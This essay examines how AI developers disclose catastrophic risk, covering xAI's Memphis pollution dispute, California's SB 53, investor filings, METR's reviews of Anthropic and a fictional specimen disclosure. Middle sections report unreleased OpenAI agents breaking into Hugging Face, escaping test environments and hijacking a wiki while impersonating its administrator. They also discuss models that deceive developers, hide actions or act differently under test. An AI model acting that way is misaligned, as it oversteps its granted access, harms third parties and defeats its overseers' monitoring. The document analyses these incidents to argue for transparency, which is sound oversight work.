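Environmental justice campaigners have already confronted one AI company, xAI, over local air pollution rather than catastrophic risk. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 xAI built a supercomputer called Colossus in an empty factory in south Memphis. Colossus provides computing power for the company's chatbot, Grok.

Boxtown, a Black neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War, is a mile from xAI's data centre. An oil refinery, a steel mill and a power station are also nearby. Air pollution was a serious problem there long before xAI arrived. According to ProPublica, a 2013 study put the cancer risk from airborne chemicals in southwest Memphis at four times the national average.

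The mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew about xAI's Memphis supercomputer before the public did, and officials at the local utility had signed agreements to keep it secret. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) reports that the city councillor for the district, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, learned of it from the television news on June 5, 2024. At the press conference that day, the head of the chamber would not say where the supercomputer would be, citing "global security concerns".

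That summer, residents noticed gas turbines on the site. In August, lawyers asked the county health department for the permits and found there were none, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The centre represents several local groups and is not a neutral source, but the health department confirmed that the turbines had no permits. It said it regulated such machines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Colossus was running by early September.

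xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the department held a public hearing on April 25, nearly eleven months after the announcement and more than seven months after Colossus started up. Hundreds of people came, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. An xAI executive, Brent Mayo, read out a statement and left before they began. ProPublica describes this as the community's only chance to hear from xAI in person, although the chamber had held at least a dozen meetings about the project by invitation.

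Residents could check what officials told them only because they had technical help. Aerial photographs that the Southern Environmental Law Center arranged in April 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site. The mayor said just 15 were running. Two weeks later, thermal images showed more than 30 giving off heat.

In June, the chamber sent nearby households a postcard with the logos of nine government agencies, which it said had authority over the site. Two of them told reporters they had no such authority, and only two others clearly oversaw air quality or public health. Bobby White, who wrote the text for the chamber, said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. Like the malathion flyers in Los Angeles, the postcard reassured people about a danger without describing it accurately.

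The health department received more than 1,000 comments and granted the permit in July (Hardiman, 2025, *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*). It said it had "carefully reviewed all public comments", according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, but ProPublica found that it had not publicly explained its decision. The department's director had already told Dries, in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*, that a permit means only that an application "meets the legal requirement to pollute the environment". If so, the department did not think it could act on residents' objection that their neighbourhood already had enough pollution, and it could have told them so.

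MLK50 (2025), a local news outlet, reported that in a hallway conversation after a public meeting, White told Boxtown residents to "get away from the speechifying" and ask questions instead. He stressed how much Memphis needed the investment, and KeShaun Pearson, who leads a local campaign against pollution, replied, "You can't kill people for it." White was offering to inform the residents, but they wanted recognition, which here meant accepting that they might have good reasons to say no.

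The chamber argued that xAI had no obligation to consult anyone because it was a private business that took no tax incentives. The land was already zoned for industry. The chamber expected the project to bring 500 well-paid jobs and a large rise in tax revenue. White told activists to change the policy if they wanted companies to behave differently. The law did let xAI arrive unannounced, but people who learn of a project on the day of the press conference have no time to change the law before the company builds it.

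Much the same happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power a second supercomputer. Neighbours complained about the noise in November 2025, and the state held its permit hearing the following February, when at least some turbines were already running. The state's regulator did respond to comments there, but the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, says the responses were wrong and has appealed against the permit.

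The NAACP has also sued xAI for running at least 27 turbines without permits. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI said it had relied on the regulator's advice that turbines on trailers were mobile and needed no permit. The judge ruled that this advice did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source. She has not yet decided what xAI must do. Mississippi's governor says that shutting the turbines down would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", as Our Tupelo reported.

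None of these disputes concerned what Grok or a later model might do. If xAI had obtained every permit and fitted the best filters, it would have made Boxtown's air cleaner without changing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Unequal shares in a risk that everyone bears

A family in Boxtown breathes more turbine exhaust than a family in Oslo, but both would die if an AI system wiped out humanity. The environmental justice movement's original complaint, unequal exposure, therefore can't be made about extinction.

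Even when everyone shares a risk, people can still object that the benefits and control are unequal. Suppose a ferry captain sails into a storm to earn a bonus for arriving on time. He will drown with his passengers if the ship sinks, so he has not pushed the danger onto them, but only he gets the bonus and steers the ship. The founders and employees of AI developers likewise share the risk of extinction with everyone else, but they own the shares and decide what to train.

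Sharing his passengers' danger does not give the captain the right to decide for them. He has reason to be careful because his own life is at stake, whereas the officials who chose the Afton site did not have to live next to it. But he may be bolder than his passengers, or want the bonus more than they want to arrive on time.

Smaller catastrophes could fall very unevenly. Imagine a 1% chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic that infects half the people in every country. If good hospitals keep deaths to 1% of those infected in one country, while 3% die in another, each person's risk of death is

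0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 20,000 in the first country, and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.03 ≈ 1 in 6,700 in the second.

Whoever raised the chance of the epidemic would have imposed three times as much risk on people in the country with worse hospitals as on people in the other. Unequal access to vaccines could widen the gap. At the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, while fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received even one.

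The poor would not always suffer most. A long power cut after a cyberattack might be worse for a family on the twentieth floor of a Chicago tower than for one that cooks on firewood and draws water from a well. A developer that publishes only a global estimate of expected deaths conceals such differences, even if the estimate is correct.

Most leading frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, so nearly four in five people live in a country with no major developer. These people cannot vote for the legislators who regulate the companies, and their towns get none of the taxes or salaries, though they may benefit from cheaper medicine or a free tutor. The European Union can set conditions for companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. Malawi's government has no such leverage, and even the EU has less leverage over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

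Living in the same country as a developer doesn't guarantee influence, as people in Boxtown found. But they had a councillor to ring, a hearing to attend and a court that would hear their case. A farmer in Malawi who objects to a model being trained in Tennessee has none of these. A company might survey her about the chatbot features she would like, but it would be treating her as a future customer rather than as someone it endangers.

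The delegates of 1991 demanded that communities near toxic waste be equal partners in decisions. It would be hard to give eight billion people that role in a company's decisions, but some of what Kettleman City needed would be much easier to provide. A developer can afford to translate a summary of its risk assessment into the world's main languages and publish it before deciding whether to train or release a model. Governments without a developer of their own could pool money for technical advisers and submit joint objections, which the company could answer in writing. The farmer would still have no veto, and the company could go ahead, as North Carolina did, but it would have to give her government its reasons while there was still time to change the plan.

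## What AI developers disclose today, and to whom

AI developers disclose a good deal about the dangers of their systems, but they disclose different information to different audiences. Anyone can read the summaries on developers' websites. California officials receive confidential reports, investors receive warnings about risks to their investments, and a few outside evaluators see internal data under terms they negotiate with the developer.

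### California's law

The most important American law on frontier AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
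|---|---|---|
| A framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally | Anyone, on the company's website | Within 30 days of any major change, with the reasons for it |
| A transparency report on each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Anyone, on the company's website | The day it releases the model |
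| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| A report of any "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovering it |
| A warning of any such incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |

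A smaller company that trains a frontier model also has to report incidents, but it only has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses.

The public summaries can contain little information. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may lawfully report that none did. It must also list the languages its model supports and give people a way to contact it, but it does not have to translate the report into any of those languages or reply to the people who write.

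SB 53 also doesn't require a standard worst-case scenario like the one in a chemical plant's plan. AI developers choose their own tests and danger thresholds, and they don't have to estimate how many people a catastrophe could affect.

Developers can redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Unlike a chemical company with a trade secret, they do not need to justify the redactions to a regulator first.

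Nobody can obtain the confidential reports through a public records request. California's legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Congress had a similar worry about chemical plants in 1999, but a plant's neighbours can still read the information in a reading room. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report giving anonymous, combined figures on incidents. Because there are so few large developers, disguising them thoroughly may leave readers with little more than the number of incidents.

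SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The new protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

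*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies know the most about their systems, California trusts them to manage the risks and publish their evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. A year after the law passed, verification was still the weaker part of this approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure it received enough information about serious incidents, and settle basic questions such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

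### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is stricter in some ways. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

European officials can demand much more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, and report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine developers up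 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Ordinary Europeans see little of this material. Companies that sign the code publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. The AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

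The US Congress has passed no comparable law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from September 2026, found no federal rule that generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws cover some cases. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that misrepresents its safeguards. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. One bill before Congress would make AI companies report model behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the Commerce Secretary ask them for evidence that they are taking precautions.

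A weak federal law could leave people less informed, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state regulation by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What investors learn

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose financially material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a share. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect on the company. Impact materiality tests whether a risk matters to the people a company affects, even if it never costs the company anything. The EU's rules on sustainability reporting use both tests.

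They can give very different answers. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would bankrupt it and kill a million people. Its shareholders' expected loss is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year,

or 0.1% of what they own, which is less than the share price might move in an hour. The expected death toll is 1,000 people a year. A cautious lawyer would still advise the company to mention the danger, but as a threat to the business.

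Defenders of financial materiality argue that harms to others eventually reach investors as fines, lawsuits or lost sales. If so, a company that warns its investors properly will also have warned them about serious harms to everyone else. To test this for AI, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from public databases and selected the 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. They sorted risks into 24 types, such as discrimination and security flaws, and checked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type.

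In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, the chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a type of risk that Alphabet had not disclosed before and did not disclose afterwards.

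Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them accountable for it. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but disinformation harms the public and rarely gives any one person a claim. The results fit this explanation without proving it, because the researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what consequences they faced for each incident.

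The study bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. All the incidents had already happened, and most came to light through the press. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were private companies. The risk category closest to catastrophe, which covers cyberattacks and weapons, was among the better disclosed. Only one company had named it by the end of 2022, but 45% of companies had by the third quarter of 2026.

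But the researchers gave companies credit for very general statements, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". An investor cannot learn from a sentence like that whether a company's model could help someone kill thousands of people.

Anthropic warned investors of existential risk in its prospectus, although extinction would leave nobody to sue the company. This is a counterexample to the idea that companies disclose only the harms they might have to pay for. Anthropic may have thought the subject too prominent to leave out, or that a smaller disaster leading up to extinction could ruin the business.

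Anyone can read Anthropic's warning for free, but investors have more recourse if it turns out to be misleading. They can sue if they buy shares and lose money because of a false statement in a prospectus, while people endangered by a false statement in a safety document must rely on California's attorney general to take up the case. A publicly traded company must also update investors every quarter and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to them.

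A prospectus is otherwise a poor source for people at risk, because companies write it for prospective investors. People who might die in an engineered epidemic would want to know which models could help start one, how testers checked for this, and whether anyone would tell them if a safeguard failed. American rules on risk factors do not require companies to explain any of this or to estimate how likely a risk is.

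### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Developers also publish safety documents that go well beyond what the law requires. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, behaviour in tests and safeguards. SB 53 allows companies to put the information it requires in a system card. In a risk report, a company explains why it thinks its models, including unreleased ones, are or are not dangerous.

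These documents are useful mainly because outsiders can check their reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

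METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. If Anthropic had published only the conclusion, outsiders could not have seen how poorly the company had supported it.

Evaluators depend on AI companies for access, and the companies often have some control over what evaluators publish. For the system card of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) worked unpaid and had ten business days to test the model. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but didn't use it, and it redacted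 nothing.

METR got much better terms for its largest project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters to people at risk because faster development leaves less time to find and respond to dangers. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let it interview researchers. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

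METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

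METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers more certain than Anthropic was. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

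METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set. On November 10, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A prospectus is written for investors, but other people had as much reason to want that information.

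Anthropic said it had removed details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. Even people who fear AI should give his reason for secrecy some weight, because rivals who learned Anthropic's methods might increase the danger. But Anthropic also makes money from keeping those methods secret, which gives it an incentive to redact too much. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

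A public authority could examine the evidence without passing it to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Under SB 53, California's officials receive only summaries of risk assessments, so they may know less about Anthropic than METR does.

### Who learned of the break-in at Hugging Face

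OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of July 11, 2026, and the public first heard about it from Hugging Face, which reported a security incident the following week. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible, according to James (2026). In the meantime, Hugging Face had to investigate by itself, and it used a Chinese model to analyse the records of the attack because Anthropic's models refused.

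On July 21, OpenAI announced that models it had not yet released had caused the Hugging Face incident, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Two days later, Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reported that the FBI would not comment and that others were asking for more transparency.

OpenAI released further details in stages. By July 30, it had disclosed that the incident involved accounts at four services, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026). In August, it gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Schneier recommended the talk to his readers in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026).

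OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. It emerged only then that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Sabin (2026) explained in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Its models had already been breaking out of their test environments. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident.

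It is doubtful whether any law required OpenAI to tell the public. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report to the state:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
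- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, and it fell far short of a catastrophe, so only the rule on deception could apply. That rule makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so the exception may not cover this case. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply got past its controls, and whether a break-in at one company shows that a catastrophe has become more likely.

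If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. It told the public sooner. The deadline would not have applied to the earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed, because it starts only when a company discovers an incident. Since such reports are confidential, the public has no right to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

Other laws would have added little. The four-day disclosure rule for material cybersecurity incidents applies only to public companies, and OpenAI was private. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Even if the code had applied, the report would have gone to officials.

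OpenAI therefore disclosed more than the law clearly required. But it could hardly have kept the basic facts secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. Disclosure matters more when the victims haven't noticed an attack. According to Merken and Scarcella, Anthropic has reported that its Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. This is some evidence that developers will admit to embarrassing incidents, though the number they have not disclosed is unknown.

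The rules for chemical plants are much easier to apply because the duty to report a leak depends on how much of the chemical escaped. The company does not first have to decide whether the leak shows that a disaster has become more likely.

### Alarming test results and unreleased models

A developer might find during a test that its new model has tried to copy itself to an outside computer, or has given a tester expert help with a pathogen. Merken and Scarcella conclude that if the safeguards hold and nobody is hurt, the company may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Existing duties to disclose generally depend on a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

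SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for the models they release. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, only the state receives a summary. Developers do not have to report deception as an incident if the test was designed to provoke it.

The exception for behaviour provoked in testing is reasonable, because testers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour and a developer that had to report every success might test less. Still, this behaviour may be the best available evidence of what the next model will do by itself. By comparison, people who live near a chemical plant can learn what it stores before anything leaks.

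The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and giving an evaluator access does not count. A company can therefore use a powerful model for months before the public learns that it exists. Unreleased models can still cause harm, as some did when they broke into Hugging Face, and they can help build their successors.

Outsiders who watch only product launches may also misjudge how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that their abilities had jumped once and then gone back to improving at the old pace. METR's data on newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz reports that including those models raised the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

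Developers have reasons to keep unreleased models secret, since announcing one could help thieves choose a target and encourage rivals to hurry. These reasons are strong for withholding a model's weights and training methods, but weaker for withholding testers' finding that the model could help someone make a weapon. Disclosing that finding might still attract people who want such a weapon.

Delays in disclosure also matter more as development speeds up. If a new generation of models takes a year to build, a three-month delay uses up a quarter of the time officials have before the next one, and half if it takes six months. Californian officials could wait about three months for a quarterly summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. People elsewhere might not hear of a model until the company releases it or something goes wrong.

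## What a meaningful disclosure of catastrophic AI risk would contain

The best test of a meaningful disclosure is what people can do after reading it. Someone with no technical training should be able to say what might happen, how likely the company thinks it is, what the company is doing about it, and what she can do herself. An outside expert should be able to check the company's claims.

A meaningful disclosure would be clear enough for ordinary readers to understand and detailed enough for experts to check. If a chief executive says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, most people can understand the claim, but experts have nothing to check. A 200-page system card contains plenty of detail, but ordinary readers would have to search through test scores for the answers they need. A developer could cheaply test whether ordinary readers understand its disclosure by giving it to a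 hundred randomly chosen people and asking them those four questions.

### Ten items and the reasons for them

| Item | Closest counterpart in an American chemical plant's plan |
|---|---|
| Named scenarios | The worst-case and alternative scenarios |
| Estimates of how likely each scenario is, with the estimators' names and disagreements | None, though European safety reports cover probability or the conditions for an accident |
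| Who would be hurt, and what they could do | The number of people within the worst-case distance, and the emergency programme |
| Incidents and near misses | The five-year accident history, without near misses |
| Safeguards, with evidence that they work | The prevention programme |
| Models in internal use | The list of hazardous chemicals on the site |
| Conditions for stopping | None |
| Expected benefits | None |
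| What the developer does not know | None |
| What the developer has withheld, and why | Only a partial one: companies must justify trade secrets to EPA |

A waterworks can leave out several of these items because the effects of chlorine on people are undisputed. Experts disagree about what AI could do, so an AI developer has to explain how it thinks the harm would come about, who disagrees, and what is still unknown.

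Scenarios come first because "catastrophic misuse" could mean many things. Chin complains that prominent people have mostly described extinction risk vaguely, without explaining the steps from today's systems to a disaster. A scenario lays out those steps, so readers can ask which ones the company's safeguards are meant to block.

A disclosure needs probability estimates from several people for each scenario, because a single number, such as an average, would hide their disagreement. It also needs to name the estimators so that readers can judge what each one knows and check whether she owns shares in the company.

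A developer could describe who would be hurt by borrowing from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which grades loss-of-control scenarios by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard it would be to stop the harm once it had begun. A disclosure using these criteria would distinguish a system that disrupts a city's hospitals for a day from one that nobody can ever switch off. People also need to know what their household could do, even if the answer is nothing.

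Because no AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, the list of incidents should include near misses. METR (2026) gave a good example of how to report them when it described two attacks on its own computers. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR said neither incident had exposed sensitive information, called both near misses, and spent more on security.

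An incident report should give both the date the company learned of the incident and the date it told the public. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, with one account imitating the administrator's name. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. With both dates, readers could see the delay without relying on a journalist to discover it.

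A company that describes its safeguards should also publish how often they failed in tests, because a filter may stop very little of what it is meant to block. The disclosure should also cover models that only the company's staff use, since unreleased models were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

A meaningful disclosure would state the conditions under which the developer will stop, specifically enough that outsiders can later check whether it kept its promise. A developer that says it will pause "if risks become unacceptable" can always decide that they have not. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, judged most of their safety frameworks to be "inadequate, barely better than nothing". It also reports a proposal that companies publish projections of their risks over the coming months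 and years, with details of what they are doing to limit them.

People cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking unless they also know the expected benefits and who would receive them. A company has a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so it should name the people who estimated them and report any doubts about the estimates, as with the risks.

A meaningful disclosure would list what the developer does not know and what it has withheld. Without these lists, readers of a report that does not mention biological weapons would probably assume that the developer tested for that risk and found nothing. But it may never have tested, or it may have found something and kept it secret.

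### A specimen

Here is how a short public summary might look. The company, the model, the people and all the figures are fictional.

> **Larkspur AI: risk summary for Wren 3, April 10** (specimen with invented figures). About 400 of our employees have used our AI model Wren 3 since March 3. We will decide on June 1 whether to release it, and before then we will answer every comment that reaches us by May 1. Someone could get past our filters and use Wren 3's help to make a virus that kills more than a million people. Our biology team puts the chance of this in the next 12 months at 5 in 100,000, and six outside experts gave answers from 1 to 50 in 100,000. An epidemic could reach every country and would be deadliest where hospitals are scarce. Wren 3 could also copy itself to other computers, and we might be unable to shut it down. Our safety team puts the chance of this in the next 12 months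 at 20 in 100,000, and five outside experts gave answers from 2 to 500 in 100,000. Dr Halloran gave the highest because she thinks Wren 3 behaves better when it detects a test, and we cannot tell how often it detects one. A sixth expert, Dr Osei, refused to give a number because he thinks nobody can estimate this. Losing control of Wren 3 might hurt nobody or everybody. On April 2, it reached an outside website through a connection that an engineer had left open. We noticed after nine hours, and nobody was hurt. We describe three near misses on page 12. Outside testers tried 5,000 times to get forbidden help with viruses, and our filters missed 130 of those attempts. We will switch Wren 3 off if our filters miss more than 250 attempts out of 5,000 in a monthly test, or if we find that it has hidden an action from us outside a test. Our head of safety can order this alone. We expect to earn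 $2 billion from Wren 3 in its first year. We think it could bring new antibiotics to patients one to three years sooner, but two of the four doctors we asked doubted this. We do not say here how testers got past our filters, because other people could copy them, but the government's safety institute has the details. We also keep our training methods secret from competitors, and nobody outside the company has seen them. You can send us a comment or write to your representative before May 1. Your health service's advice on epidemics would help in an epidemic, but we know of nothing a household could do about a loss of control.

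A reader with no technical training could answer all four questions from this page. An expert could use it to find weaknesses. Larkspur's filters stopped 97.4% of attempts, which sounds good, but someone who kept trying would have a much better chance than 2.6%. If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.974<sup>50</sup> ≈ 73%.

Larkspur would need to show that it blocks people long before their fiftieth attempt. The expert would also want to know who chose the 5,000 attempts, since attempts that are easy to block would make the filters look better than they are. A one-page summary cannot settle these questions, so it would have to come with the full test results.

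### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that the models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes".

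Anthropic gave arguments and evidence for this conclusion, but the sentence itself is hard to test. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and the statement gives no date by which a catastrophe would prove it wrong. A more checkable version, again with invented figures, might read:

> We estimate a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 that, before December 31, 2027, this model will act against our instructions and cause an incident that kills more than 50 people. In 20,000 sessions last month, our staff found three in which it tried to hide an action. If they find more than ten such sessions in any month, we will stop using the model until an outside reviewer has explained the cause.

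An auditor could count the sessions again, and anyone could see whether the company stopped after an eleventh hidden action. The probability is harder to check. If nobody died by the end of 2027, estimates of one in 500 and one in a million would both be consistent with that outcome. Outsiders could test the company's judgement only by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened, including forecasts of smaller, more frequent events.

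Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make the same case against words like "significantly". If a company predicts that AI will multiply cyberattack damage by ten, and damage is unchanged the next year, everyone can see that something was wrong with the prediction. If it predicts only a "significant" increase, it can claim to be right after almost any rise.

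### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Precise claims are of limited use if nobody knows how to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that AI companies and evaluators should publish their evidence and not only their conclusions. She was responding to growing talk of having outsiders "verify" companies' safety claims, which she thought was premature. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

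She first argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even over a few months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control are therefore too general to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

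Cotra concludes that people most need far more concrete evidence, both from companies and from outsiders who investigate them. She thinks investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them. She also thinks they should publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust only the investigators' honesty and not their judgement on hard scientific questions.

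She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's methods to try them, which matters because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They could die in a catastrophe like anyone else but have much less to gain from faster progress, so she thinks they would balance safety and speed differently. The public could tell good evaluators from bad, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

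Cotra admits that full openness is impossible. METR explained its methods in its report on the break-in at Hugging Face but did not publish its prompts or code. Her standard was harder to meet six weeks later, when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to trust METR's judgement in the way Cotra wanted to avoid.

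Her argument is about scientists and standards, and publishing evidence alone would help the bus driver only indirectly. If dozens of independent scientists can examine the evidence behind a one-page summary, a misleading summary is more likely to cause a public argument. Developers can also make some checkable claims before the science is settled, such as how many attempts their filters missed or when they will stop using a model.

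### Whether the estimates would be false precision

Some critics think developers should not publish probabilities of catastrophe at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records their reasoning that any such figure is speculation, because a valid probability needs past occurrences and a known mechanism, and an AI catastrophe has neither. On this view, a company that publishes a figure such as "3%" makes a guess look like a measurement.

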